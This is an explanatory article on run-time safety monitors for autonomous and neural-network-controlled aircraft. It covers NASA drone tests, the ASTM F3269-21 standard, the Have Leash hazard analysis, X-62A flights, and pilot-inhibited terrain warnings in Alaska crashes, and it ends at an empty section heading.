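# Switching Run-Time Safety Monitors Off and On Again in Autonomous Aircraft

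## What a run-time monitor does and how it can be switched off

A run-time safety monitor is trusted software or hardware that watches an aircraft's controller during flight. It corrects or replaces the controller's commands when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit, such as the edge of its permitted airspace or a minimum distance from another aircraft. Engineers use this design, called run-time assurance (RTA), when they cannot show before take-off that a controller will always act safely. The standard example is a neural network that flies an aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that testing an autonomous controller by traditional means could take hundreds of billions of hours. With RTA, engineers have to prove the safety of the monitor and whatever takes over when it intervenes,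 but not of the neural network. Both the monitor and its backup can be fairly simple.

Operators can often switch such a monitor off. While it is off, the aircraft may enter a state that the monitor was designed to prevent. If operators then switch the monitor back on, it has to deal with that state, which its designers may never have equipped it to do.

### One flight through the loop

Between July 2022 and October 2023, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center made 54 drone flights, most of them with an eight-rotor aircraft, in which a run-time monitor could command the autopilot. The autopilot was a commercial product that lacked the safety evidence normally required in aviation. The drones flew within a triangle about 0.6 km on each side, bounded by a geofence, a boundary that exists only as coordinates in software. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk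 Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes the equipment in enough detail to trace what happens as a drone approaches the geofence. Suppose a bad waypoint sends the drone towards one edge.

The loop begins with a satellite receiver that supplies the drone's position and other sensors that supply its speed, battery charge and motor health. The autopilot, or *primary controller*, flies the mission. It turns these readings into commands that carry the drone to the next waypoint, even if that waypoint is a bad one.

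The *monitor* runs a separate calculation. NASA's geofence monitor, Safeguard, for example, continuously predicts where the drone would come down if it lost all power at that moment. Safeguard warns when the drone nears the boundary and commands an immediate landing once the predicted path crosses it. The *backup controller*, a simple, trusted controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the monitor intervenes, carries out the landing. A selector switch passes one controller's commands to the aircraft and blocks the other's.

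NASA's drone also carried monitors for other hazards, including obstacles, battery charge and people on the ground, so its selector had to rank their recommendations. It put an immediate landing first, then a flight to an assigned landing point, then a hover. All three were modes of the same commercial autopilot, so none of them would help if the autopilot itself could no longer control the aircraft. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full RTA design would have an independent, highly assured controller for that case.

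The monitor then repeats this loop, and the rate affects how far the aircraft flies between checks. The obstacle monitor compared positions twice a second and raised an alert when the drone was within 15 metres of a building. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres between comparisons, a third of that margin.

The primary controller can also be a person. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats a human pilot and a neural network alike in this respect, because the monitor works without information about how the primary controller produces its commands. This is one reason why evidence from crewed aircraft is relevant to drones.

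### Switching, filtering and latching

Safeguard is a *switching* monitor, so either the autopilot flies the mission or the drone lands. Designers can verify a few fixed backup manoeuvres in advance, and operators can learn to recognise them. However, the switch is abrupt, and a switching monitor may also chatter, flipping rapidly between the two controllers while the aircraft stays near the point of intervention.

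A *filtering* monitor leaves the primary controller in the loop and alters its commands as little as safety allows. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents one that keeps a simulated aeroplane inside a geofence and clear of other aircraft at the same time. The filter calculates a safety margin based on the distance to the fence or to the other aircraft. It lets the margin shrink quickly when the aeroplane is far from danger, more slowly as it nears the boundary, and not at all once it is there. Among the commands that meet this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command, so the aeroplane turns away from the fence smoothly rather than abruptly.

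The mathematical guarantee behind that filter is that an aeroplane that starts in a safe state will stay safe. It does not cover recovery from an unsafe state. The basic formulation also sets no limit on how hard the filter may command the aeroplane to roll, pitch or accelerate. Molnar and colleagues tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulation and left a formal treatment of those limits to later work.

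*Latching* determines how an intervention ends. An unlatched monitor releases control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears, while a latched monitor keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Examples in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues include flying the backup trajectory for a fixed time, reaching a particular configuration, and waiting for a human operator to assess the problem and return control. Some designs may require a supervised computer reset. In the most extreme case, the monitor never returns control. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, gives the example of a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center, where the monitor keeps the drone away from populated areas by terminating the flight if it violates its geofence.

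### Why the safe set is smaller than it looks

The *safe set* contains only the states from which a vehicle can keep every limit from now on, given what it can physically do. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from the set of all states in which the vehicle is breaking no limit now. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is breaking no limit, because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid crashing.

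Whether a drone near the fence around its permitted airspace is in the safe set depends on its speed and braking power as well as its position. Suppose it flies straight at the fence at 15 metres a second and can slow down by 3 metres a second every second. It needs 37.5 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the fence it is still in permitted airspace, but it will leave if it can only brake. At 5 metres a second it would need little more than 4 metres to stop, so the same position would be well inside the safe set. A heavier load or a failed motor can shrink the set.

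For this reason a monitor has to act at the edge of the safe set, while the aircraft still looks fine. Someone watching on a map may see the monitor intervene while the drone is well inside the fence and conclude, sometimes correctly, that the intervention was a mistake.

The choice of backup controller further limits the states a monitor can rely on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman aircraft that must stay 30 metres from its leader but is closing too fast for any controller to turn, climb or descend in time. If the only backup manoeuvre is a climb, the monitor also can't rely on states from which only a turn would work. Designers can compute the usable states before flight, or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and check that it breaks no limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can stay, such as a hover or a holding circle.

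The boundary of the safe region can also move. Molnar and colleagues let the region vary with time because other aircraft move and a geofence may change during flight. An aircraft can therefore leave the safe region while its monitor is off, even if it holds a steady, sensible course.

### Who can switch it off, and what "off" means

On NASA's drone, the operator was a remote pilot, who used one channel of a handheld radio controller to open and close a relay between the autopilot and the computer that ran the monitors. When the relay was open, no command from the monitors could reach the aircraft.

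Larger test aircraft may carry the operator on board. Hobbs and colleagues analyze "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A safety pilot sits in the wingman aircraft and can take control at any time. Both this pilot and a test engineer can turn the run-time monitor off. The candidate aircraft, a modified F-16 and a Learjet, also have built-in safety trips that disconnect both the neural network and the monitor without anyone deciding to do so, and restore the aircraft's ordinary handling.

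"Off" is one of several conditions in which a monitor does not intervene, and they call for different responses from the operator.

| State | Is the monitor checking the aircraft? | Can it change the commands? | What brings the state about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes, but it has found no reason to | Normal flight |
| Intervening | Yes | Yes, and it is doing so | The aircraft nears the edge of the safe set |
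| Disabled | No, or its results go nowhere | No | An operator or another protective system switches it off |
| Overridden | Yes, up to the operator's decision | Not for this event | An operator lets the flight continue despite the monitor's finding |
| Inhibited | Often | Not while the condition lasts | Designers block intervention in a certain flight phase or condition |
| Failed | Not reliably | Not reliably | A fault affects the monitor, its sensors or its backup controller |

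Designers inhibit a monitor where its intervention would be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that Auto GCAS, the ground-collision monitor on American F-16 fighters, does not pull the aircraft up during aerial refuelling or landing. Overriding a monitor, by contrast, is a judgement about a single event. In one NASA flight, the battery monitor called for an immediate landing. The pilot opened the relay and put the drone into a hover, and the ground station operator confirmed that the battery was low. The pilot then flew the drone by hand towards its launch point and let the autopilot land it there instead.

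That pilot overrode the monitor by disabling it, because the relay was the available tool. A disabled monitor stays off until someone remembers to restore it, even though an override should end with the event that prompted it.

A monitor can be disabled by disconnecting it from the autopilot or by cutting its power. An open relay on NASA's drone did not stop the monitors from computing. In an earlier series of 61 flights, Ancel and colleagues kept them disconnected from the autopilot throughout and logged what the monitors would have done. A monitor that loses power has no recommendation ready when it comes back on.

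Unless the monitor is intervening, an onlooker cannot tell which of these states it is in, because the aircraft flies normally under its primary controller even if the monitor has failed. The operator depends on a status display to tell the states apart. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues list status values that show whether the RTA system is active, intervening, off or faulty.

Human-factors research has two terms for what goes wrong when the operator loses track of what the system is doing. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect.

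### Re-engagement is not the same as handing back control

People may say "the system is back" either when control is handed back or when the monitor is re-engaged. *Handing back control* means that the primary controller resumes the mission after the backup controller has dealt with a danger. The monitor has been on throughout. *Re-engagement* means switching a disabled monitor on again during flight. The primary controller or the pilot has been flying with nothing to overrule it, so the aircraft may no longer be in the safe set.

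The software on NASA's drone would accept a return to the waypoint plan only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and velocity and a valid set of waypoints, and the pilot gave permission through the throttle setting. To re-engage the monitor, the pilot only had to close a relay. In one flight, Ancel and colleagues write, the pilot did so once satisfied that the drone was on the correct course, so the check was the pilot's own judgement.

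In another of their flights, F097, a monitor had just sent the drone towards its assigned landing point because of a crowd below. The crowds and buildings in these tests existed only in software. The pilot opened the relay to disconnect the monitors, hovered briefly and resumed the waypoint plan under the autopilot alone. About half a minute later the drone was in a narrow corridor between two buildings, above a dense crowd. The monitors were still producing two recommendations every second, to land immediately because of the crowd and to hover because of the buildings. When the pilot closed the relay, the selector took the higher-ranked recommendation, to land immediately, and the drone began to descend on the spot.

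The pilot regained control within seconds, and Ancel and colleagues reasonably count the event as a success, because it was a test and the software followed its priority table. But the software accepted a switch to immediate landing from any autopilot state, so once the relay closed, no further condition had to be met before the descent began. Over a crowd, a pilot who closed the relay only to restore protection, unaware of the pending command, would have had an automation surprise.

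### What ASTM F3269-21 prescribes

The main industry standard for this architecture is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by ASTM, an international standards organisation. It replaced a first edition from 2017. ASTM's catalogue marks it as active, and the May 2026 contents list for the volume that contains its drone standards includes it with no successor (ASTM, 2026).

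The ASTM architecture is the loop described above, but it calls the primary controller the "Complex Function" and a backup controller a "Recovery Function". It also adds an input manager, which checks sensor data for errors and inconsistencies before the monitor uses them. The monitor must evaluate behaviour continuously and give the switch exactly one selection at any moment. It must support transitions from primary to backup, from one backup to another, and from backup to primary again. Designers must account for every delay between sensor reading and completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers, and make sure that the system detects and handles failures of its own components.

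Two boundaries organise the scheme. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks the acceptable limits, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole RTA system. The inner one is a trigger threshold, at which the monitor calls in the backup controller. ASTM sets out four scenarios:

- The aircraft never reaches the threshold, and the primary controller keeps flying.
- It crosses the threshold, recovers, and the primary controller resumes.
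- It crosses the threshold and stays between the two boundaries, safely, under the backup controller.
- It crosses both, and the system has failed.

In such a design, the safety case rests mainly on the monitor. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues explain in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that a designer may build the primary controller to a lower level of development rigour than the aircraft function requires, but the monitor must meet the highest level the function requires. Disabling the monitor therefore leaves the aircraft under a controller that could not be certified for that function on its own.

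F3269-21 has no requirements on whether an operator may disable the monitor, who may do so, what the operator must see while it is off, or what must be true before it comes back on. The standard does allow a human to act as the primary controller or as the backup. In one of its worked examples, summarised by Nagarajan and colleagues, the pilot can disengage a machine-learning autopilot or take the yoke, but this switches off the primary controller, not the monitor. The same article, written by members of the working group while the second edition was still in ballot, leaves the special problems of piloted operation to future work.

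ASTM F3269-21 requires the selector switch to accept its selection only from the monitor, so an override button wired straight to the selector would violate the standard. An off switch has to work through the monitor's own logic or act from outside, as NASA's relay did. The standard defines "coverage" as the overlap between the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some backup can deal with it, and operation outside this coverage is outside the standard's scope. With the only monitor off there is no overlap, so on a plain reading F3269-21 does not apply to that flight.

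The first edition gave slightly more attention to the operator. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the 2017 text urged manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because they "undermine user confidence in the system". The second edition asks designers for an acceptable false alarm rate and omits the remark about confidence.

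All four of ASTM's scenarios start with the primary controller in charge and the system inside the trigger threshold. None describes a monitor coming on when the aircraft is already past the threshold or the outer bounds, which is the most important gap for re-engagement.

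## The off-and-on hazard in a flight-test safety analysis

One table row in the hazard analysis for Have Leash, the hypothetical flight test introduced above, describes a monitor that comes on when the aircraft has already broken a limit. ASTM F3269-21 does not describe this case. Hobbs and colleagues wrote the analysis in 2022 to find safety requirements before anyone built the system. They were the first to apply STPA, a hazard-analysis method explained below, to a neural network controller inside an RTA system.

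### The test

The neural network has to bring the wingman from some distance away to an assigned position near the leader and hold it there. It learns by reinforcement learning, trial and error in simulation with rewards for good flying. The RTA is a filtering monitor that keeps the wingman inside the test range and no closer to the leader than a minimum distance.

Hobbs and colleagues chose low-risk conditions for the flight tests. The aircraft fly by day in clear weather, with no traffic nearby except perhaps a photo plane, and the leader flies a pre-planned manoeuvre. In early flights the leader can be a simulation on the ground, so a mistake can't cause a collision.

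For each test point, a short trial planned in advance, the test engineer on board the wingman switches on the network and the RTA together. Afterwards the engineer switches both off, and the safety pilot flies the aircraft until the next test point. A single flight can therefore include several activations, each starting from a position the safety pilot has just flown to. The crew can also switch off the RTA without switching off the network.

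Have Raider, an earlier test with a similar formation task, avoided the problem. Its aircraft had an automatic collision-avoidance system that only recorded when it would have intervened, and preventing collisions was mainly the safety pilot's job.

### From losses to requirements

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the outcomes to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. It covers design errors, human decisions and bad interactions between working parts, as well as broken components. It therefore suits the off-and-on hazard, in which the switch, the RTA and the aircraft may all work as designed.

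Hobbs and colleagues first list five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They then list six hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. The RTA exists to prevent two of them: H1, in which the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain, and H3, in which it leaves its permitted airspace. Another hazard, H4, is an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, which a monitor could itself cause when it intervenes.

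The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. The outer level of the Have Leash diagram shows the ground station, the leader, the wingman and other aircraft. The inner level shows 17 signals inside the wingman, labelled W1 to W17.

For each signal, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. These include giving a command in the wrong situation, failing to give one when it is needed, giving one too early or too late, and continuing one for too long or too short a time. The analysts then write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action might happen, and requirements to prevent them. For example, the safety pilot's command (signal W5) is unsafe if it comes too late to prevent a collision. In one scenario, this happens because the pilot has lost sight of the leader, so the analysts add a requirement that the pilot should end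 the test if they become distracted or lose sight of the leader for too long.

### Three layers of protection

The RTA, one of three protective layers on the wingman, guards against collisions and geofence violations. A second layer, the envelope protection monitor, operates the test aircraft's built-in safety trips. It tracks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and transfers control to the safety pilot if one goes out of range.

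The safety pilot is the last layer and has the broadest role. The pilot backs up the RTA on collisions and the geofence, and also watches for conditions that are undesirable but not forbidden, such as lingering in the leader's jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues require that the pilot be told that the RTA doesn't prevent these conditions.

The envelope protection monitor, one of the three layers, does not track the wingman's distance to the leader or the fence. A wingman could fly out of the test range with normal airspeed and angle of attack. With the RTA off, the safety pilot is therefore the only layer on board that protects against H1 and H3. The ground station and the leader can call off the test by radio, but they can't fly the wingman. An operational drone would have no safety pilot on board.

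### The switch and the status display

The crew switch the RTA on and off through signal W12, which also carries settings such as the acceptable level of risk. Signal W7 returns the RTA's status, and separate signals show whether the envelope protection monitor is working and whose commands are reaching the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues credit the STPA process with showing that the design needed W12, the on/off signal, and the five signals numbered after it.

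However, their published tables do not analyse W12 or W7. If we apply the STPA categories to W12, we easily find several unsafe actions. The crew could switch the RTA off when the wingman is close to the fence, forget to switch it back on before the network resumes flying, or switch it on too late to help. Only the last of these appears in the tables, as one explanation for a missing RTA command rather than as an unsafe command from the crew. The tables include no requirement on when the crew may switch the RTA off.

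In their analysis of W8, the status signal from the envelope protection monitor, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a wrong or missing status could leave the pilot unaware that they need to fly the aircraft. A study of W7 might have found a similar hazard, since a wrong RTA status could leave the crew unaware that nothing is guarding the geofence.

### The row in the tables

The off-and-on hazard appears under W2, the signal that carries the RTA's commands to the selector switch. The unsafe control action is that the RTA sends no command when the aircraft needs one to keep its distance or stay inside the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues give three ways this could happen, each with its own requirement.

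| Why no command arrives | Requirement | When the crew find out |
|---|---|---|
| The data link between the RTA and the selector drops out | RL2.W2.13: the selector alerts the pilot | After the signal has stopped |
| No safe command exists | RL2.W2.14: the RTA alerts the pilot that it has failed | After the RTA has looked for a command |
| The crew turned the RTA off and then on again in flight, with a limit already broken | RL2.W2.15: the interface checks for a violation while the RTA is off and alerts the crew | Before they turn the RTA back on |

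Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why a crew would turn the RTA off. One possible reason is nuisance activations, which Hobbs and Li mention as a cause of people switching automation off (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023).

Suppose the crew turn the RTA off, and the wingman then drifts closer to the leader than the minimum distance. The envelope protection monitor does not react, because the aircraft is flying normally. When the crew turn the RTA back on, it searches for a command that satisfies its limits from the present position. There may not be one, for mathematical reasons that a later section explains.

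Under other requirements in the same tables, the RTA should then report a failure, and the selector, which has received no command, should give control to the safety pilot. The pilot then has to fly an aircraft that is already too close to another one, moments after handing over control. A pilot who is watching the leader and has a hand on the stick may manage this, but it is a poor time to learn that the RTA can't help. RL2.W2.15 is valuable because it lets the crew learn this earlier, while they can still fly back to a safe position.

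However, the interface only has to alert the crew, who can still turn the RTA on. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify what the alert should look like or what the crew should do about it. They describe their requirements as early research and accept that other requirements might work as well. Nobody had built the interface or tried the alert on pilots. The row is therefore good evidence that specialists considered the hazard credible, but it includes no estimate of how often the hazard would occur or how well an alert would work.

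### Is a limit broken, or can the aircraft still keep it?

Under RL2.W2.15, the interface checks whether the aircraft is currently violating a limit. Elsewhere in the paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe a stronger check for when the crew start a test point. This check has to confirm that the wingman is far enough from the geofence for the system to still prevent a violation.

A rough calculation shows the difference. The paper includes a formula for the radius of an aircraft's turn:

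radius in feet = (speed in knots)² ÷ (11.26 × tangent of the bank angle)

At 300 knots and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius of a level turn is about 4,600 feet. An aircraft flying straight at a fence needs at least that much room to turn parallel to it. Suppose the crew switch on the RTA when the fence is 3,000 feet ahead, about six seconds away. The wingman is still inside its permitted airspace, so the check in RL2.W2.15 would not raise an alert. But if the RTA can't bank the aircraft beyond 60 degrees, a level turn will carry it across the fence.

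At a bank of 75 degrees the turn radius falls to about 2,100 feet, and the same aircraft could turn in time, pulling almost 4 g. So a check on whether the RTA can still prevent a violation needs to include how hard the RTA is allowed to turn, as well as the aircraft's position, speed and heading.

The start-up check is less clear about the leader. The wingman must start far enough away "that safety constraints were satisfied", which could mean only that the two aircraft are not too close at that moment. If so, the check would miss a wingman that is closing too fast to stop, like the one described earlier.

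It is hard to see why re-engagement should get the weaker check. In both cases the RTA comes on in a state that someone else has chosen. If anything, re-engagement mid-test seems riskier, because the crew have had less chance to set up the starting position. The checks may differ only because they came from different parts of an unfinished analysis.

### Where the check should run

Hobbs and colleagues report that the team debated whether to run the start-up check in the RTA or in the crew's interface, and chose the interface. The check and the feedback to the pilot should come before anything goes to the RTA over W12. RL2.W2.15 also places the re-engagement check in the interface.

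Hobbs and colleagues do not record the arguments, but there are reasonable ones on both sides. A check in the interface warns the crew while the RTA still has no control over the aircraft. It can also catch a badly entered geofence before the RTA starts to enforce it. This mattered because the crew would have to enter new geofences during the flight as the available airspace changed. A new geofence can put the wingman outside its permitted airspace even if the aircraft is flying normally. They therefore assumed that the safety pilot would be flying whenever the geofence changed, and that the pilot would get an immediate alert if this wasn't feasible.

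The RTA, however, already has most of the information needed for the check. It receives the positions of both aircraft, has the limits and can calculate whether a safe command exists. An interface would need its own copy of this information, and if that copy were outdated, the interface could allow the RTA to be switched on in a situation it cannot handle. The Have Leash diagram omits the interface for simplicity, so it doesn't show how the interface would get the aircraft's position.

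The two options can also be combined. The RTA could keep calculating while disabled, as the monitors on NASA's drone did behind their open relay, and the interface could show the result before the crew switch the RTA on. The section on designing the check discusses this combination further.

### The later assurance case

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their results in an *assurance case*, a structured argument in which each claim is supported by smaller claims and eventually by evidence such as proofs, simulations and reviews. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), which Hobbs co-authored, presents an assurance case for a neural network with a filtering RTA. The design builds on the Have Leash control diagram. The team wanted to satisfy two American military airworthiness criteria that are hard to meet by testing a neural network directly. Their argument requires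 51 pieces of evidence.

The central claim is that the RTA's commands will keep the aircraft within its safety limits as long as it is under the "uninterrupted control" of the network and the RTA. Switching the RTA off interrupts that control, so the claim no longer applies to the flight.

Switching the RTA back on does not automatically restore the claim, because the claim rests on mathematical induction. If the aircraft satisfies the filter's conditions at one time step, the filter can find a command that will satisfy them at the next. This works only if the aircraft satisfies the conditions at the first step, which somebody has to establish again after the RTA has been off. A re-engagement check could do so, but only if it tested those same conditions, which are stricter than the test in RL2.W2.15.

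Rowanhill and colleagues do not discuss switching the RTA off and on, and they leave out the part of the argument about faults. However, they add a component that is not in the Have Leash diagram. It sets the operating modes of the network and the RTA, and they class its functions as safety-critical. If the re-engagement check is in the crew's interface, that interface should probably be classed as safety-critical too, because an error there could put the aircraft outside the conditions on which the argument depends.

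### What has flown since

No one seems to have published an account of flying Have Leash, but AI agents have flown one of its two candidate aircraft, the modified F-16 known as the X-62A VISTA. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 such flight tests in December 2022. According to Kohler, of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target in April 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. DARPA (2026), the American defence research agency, announced that by July 2026 an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

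These flights show that AI agents can control a fighter, but they are weak evidence about RTA. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, describes the X-62A as following AI commands "within user limits". Either a filtering RTA or the aircraft's built-in safety trips could have enforced those limits.

Other teams have flown neural networks with RTA. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones to rehearse a spacecraft inspection. Neural networks controlled the drones while an RTA system enforced limits on position and velocity. Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with RTA, as cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

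Have Leash was meant to be the first test of a filtering RTA on a full-scale aircraft. Its closest successor took place in September 2024, when the X-62A made five flights with a filtering RTA called Guardrails and a human pilot in place of the neural network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. Singletary and colleagues believe the X-62A was the first full-scale aeroplane to fly with a controller based on control barrier functions, the mathematics that Have Leash would have used.

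Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates a safety margin, *h*, which reaches zero when the turn is only just enough to keep every limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero, and stays at 1 when the margin is negative. Guardrails would therefore still produce a command if someone switched it on too late, but the proof that the aircraft will stay safe would not apply.

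Over 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a geofence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a maximum of 4 g. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and the altitude limits, and exceeded the g limits only by fractions of a g. It bobbed up and down near an altitude limit while the pilot kept pushing against the filter. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails was not designed to prevent.

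These results support the geofence half of Have Leash. They don't cover collision avoidance, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work. Molnar and colleagues, including Hobbs and two of the Guardrails researchers, had combined collision avoidance with geofencing only in simulation.

Singletary and colleagues also report no flight test in which the pilot broke a limit with Guardrails off and then switched it on. The altitude test, for instance, began at just under 21,000 feet, near the middle of the permitted band. Guardrails gave control back to the pilot many times, but it stayed on each time. In one test the pilot took over and disengaged it, which ended the experiment.

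## Why operators switch monitors off

Hobbs and colleagues did not explain why a Have Leash crew might turn the RTA off mid-flight. Crews of other aircraft have told researchers and accident investigators why they turn monitors off. The best-documented complaint is that the monitor activates when it isn't needed.

### The arithmetic of nuisance activations

Real emergencies are rare in aviation, so even a good monitor can produce many more nuisance activations than useful ones. Suppose a monitor activates needlessly once per 100 flight hours, and the aircraft needs it once per 100,000 hours. Even if it catches every real danger, over 100,000 hours it activates 1,000 times needlessly and once when needed, so 99.9% of its activations are needless. These rates are invented, but any large gap between the two produces the same pattern.

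Suppose 200 pilots share those 100,000 hours, each flying 500 hours a year. Each pilot has about five needless activations that year, and only one pilot has a real emergency. The other 199 could have left the monitor off all year without harm, so their own experience gives them little reason to keep it on.

The trade-off is different across the whole fleet, where leaving the monitor on causes 1,000 interruptions and saves one aircraft. That is worthwhile if the interruptions are merely annoying, but it may not be if they are dangerous, for example because the monitor puts the aircraft into a hard climb near other traffic.

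Designers can improve the ratio by making the monitor wait longer before it acts. At one needless activation per 10,000 hours, the ratio falls to ten to one. But a monitor that waits longer is more likely to act too late. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues use lift doors as a contrast. The doors should almost never close on a person, and false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs. A fighter's monitor interrupts a mission each time it intervenes, so its designers can tolerate very few false alarms.

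### Auto GCAS and its off switch

Auto GCAS takes the controls of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continually predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. When that path comes within a safety buffer above the terrain, Auto GCAS flies the recovery. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

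The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions last. To avoid harm, the system must let the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it must not start one if a subsystem it depends on has failed. To avoid interference, it must have an off switch and let the pilot choose the level of protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order of priorities was critical to getting the system accepted.

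During a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This is only one pilot's guess about other pilots, but if it is right, false fly-ups must be very rare for pilots to leave the system on. If a pilot flies 2,000 hours in a career, the chance of ever having a false fly-up stays below 10% only if they happen less than about once per 19,000 hours.

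The engineers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that starts within those 1.5 seconds counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in that time.

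Pilots who fly very low on purpose can select a "min" mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection, instead of switching Auto GCAS off. Hobbs and colleagues also cite research in which three things helped pilots to trust the system: having an off switch, the familiar recovery manoeuvre and, for test pilots, knowing that the system was 98% reliable. These findings cover pilots' attitudes but not how often they flew with Auto GCAS off.

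The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. In 2023 Hobbs and Li credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, up from the nine lives Hook and Skoog had counted earlier in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Each rescue depended on the system being on, which is a good argument for a design that pilots will tolerate.

### Terrain warnings in Alaska

Pilots may switch a monitor off when its threshold doesn't suit the way they fly, as happened on small commercial aircraft in Alaska. Many of these aircraft carry a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database and warns the pilot by voice and on a display. Pilots switched it off even though it never takes the controls and a nuisance alert takes only some of their attention.

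US rules allowed these aircraft to cruise as low as 500 feet above the ground in good visibility. Many of them carried Class B TAWS, which gave alerts in cruise below 700 feet. A pilot flying legally between those heights, with a clear view of the ground, could hear constant, needless warnings for most of a flight, compared with five needless activations a year in the arithmetic above.

In June 2015 a sightseeing floatplane operated by Promech Air hit a mountain near Ketchikan, killing the pilot and eight passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found the TAWS switch set to "inhibit". According to Plane & Pilot, a passenger's photograph showed it in that position during the flight. Several tour pilots told investigators that they had inhibited the warnings because of frequent nuisance alerts.

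The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017) concludes that nuisance alerts, and pilots' use of the inhibit switch in response, prevent TAWS from giving its intended protection to aircraft that often fly below its threshold. However, the NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's decision to continue into cloud and to a company culture that tolerated flying in hazardous weather, and did not include the inhibited warnings in the probable cause.

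The NTSB gave them more weight after Hageland Aviation's flight 3153 hit a ridge near Togiak in October 2016, killing both pilots and their passenger. The physical evidence was weaker this time. Investigators found the switch in its normal position, but the impact could have moved it, and damage to a memory chip had destroyed the record of its setting. They therefore simulated the flight and found that, on the assumed path, an active TAWS would have sounded almost continuously during the cruise. Hageland's pilots routinely inhibited the system, and a second Hageland crew, who left two minutes later on a similar route, had done so that day. The NTSB judged that the crew of flight 3153 had probably inhibited theirs too.

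In the simulation, an active TAWS would have given continuous cautions from 46 seconds before impact and "pull up" warnings from 36 seconds. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) describes this as enough time to escape. Among the contributing causes, it lists that Hageland tolerated crews routinely inhibiting the alerts and gave poor guidance on restoring them.

Hageland's chief pilot defended the practice by saying that crews could inhibit TAWS only when they could see that they were clear of terrain. The NTSB replied that the collisions happened later, after the crews had flown into poor visibility. A pilot could therefore switch the warnings off for a sound reason and still have them off when that reason no longer applied.

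The NTSB cites four earlier fatal crashes in Alaska, including Promech's, in which pilots had inhibited their terrain warnings. Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) reports another crash with the system inhibited. These cases are strong evidence that the practice was common, but investigators can't tell how much it raised the risk without also knowing how many flights landed safely with the warnings inhibited.

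### Forgetting to switch it back on

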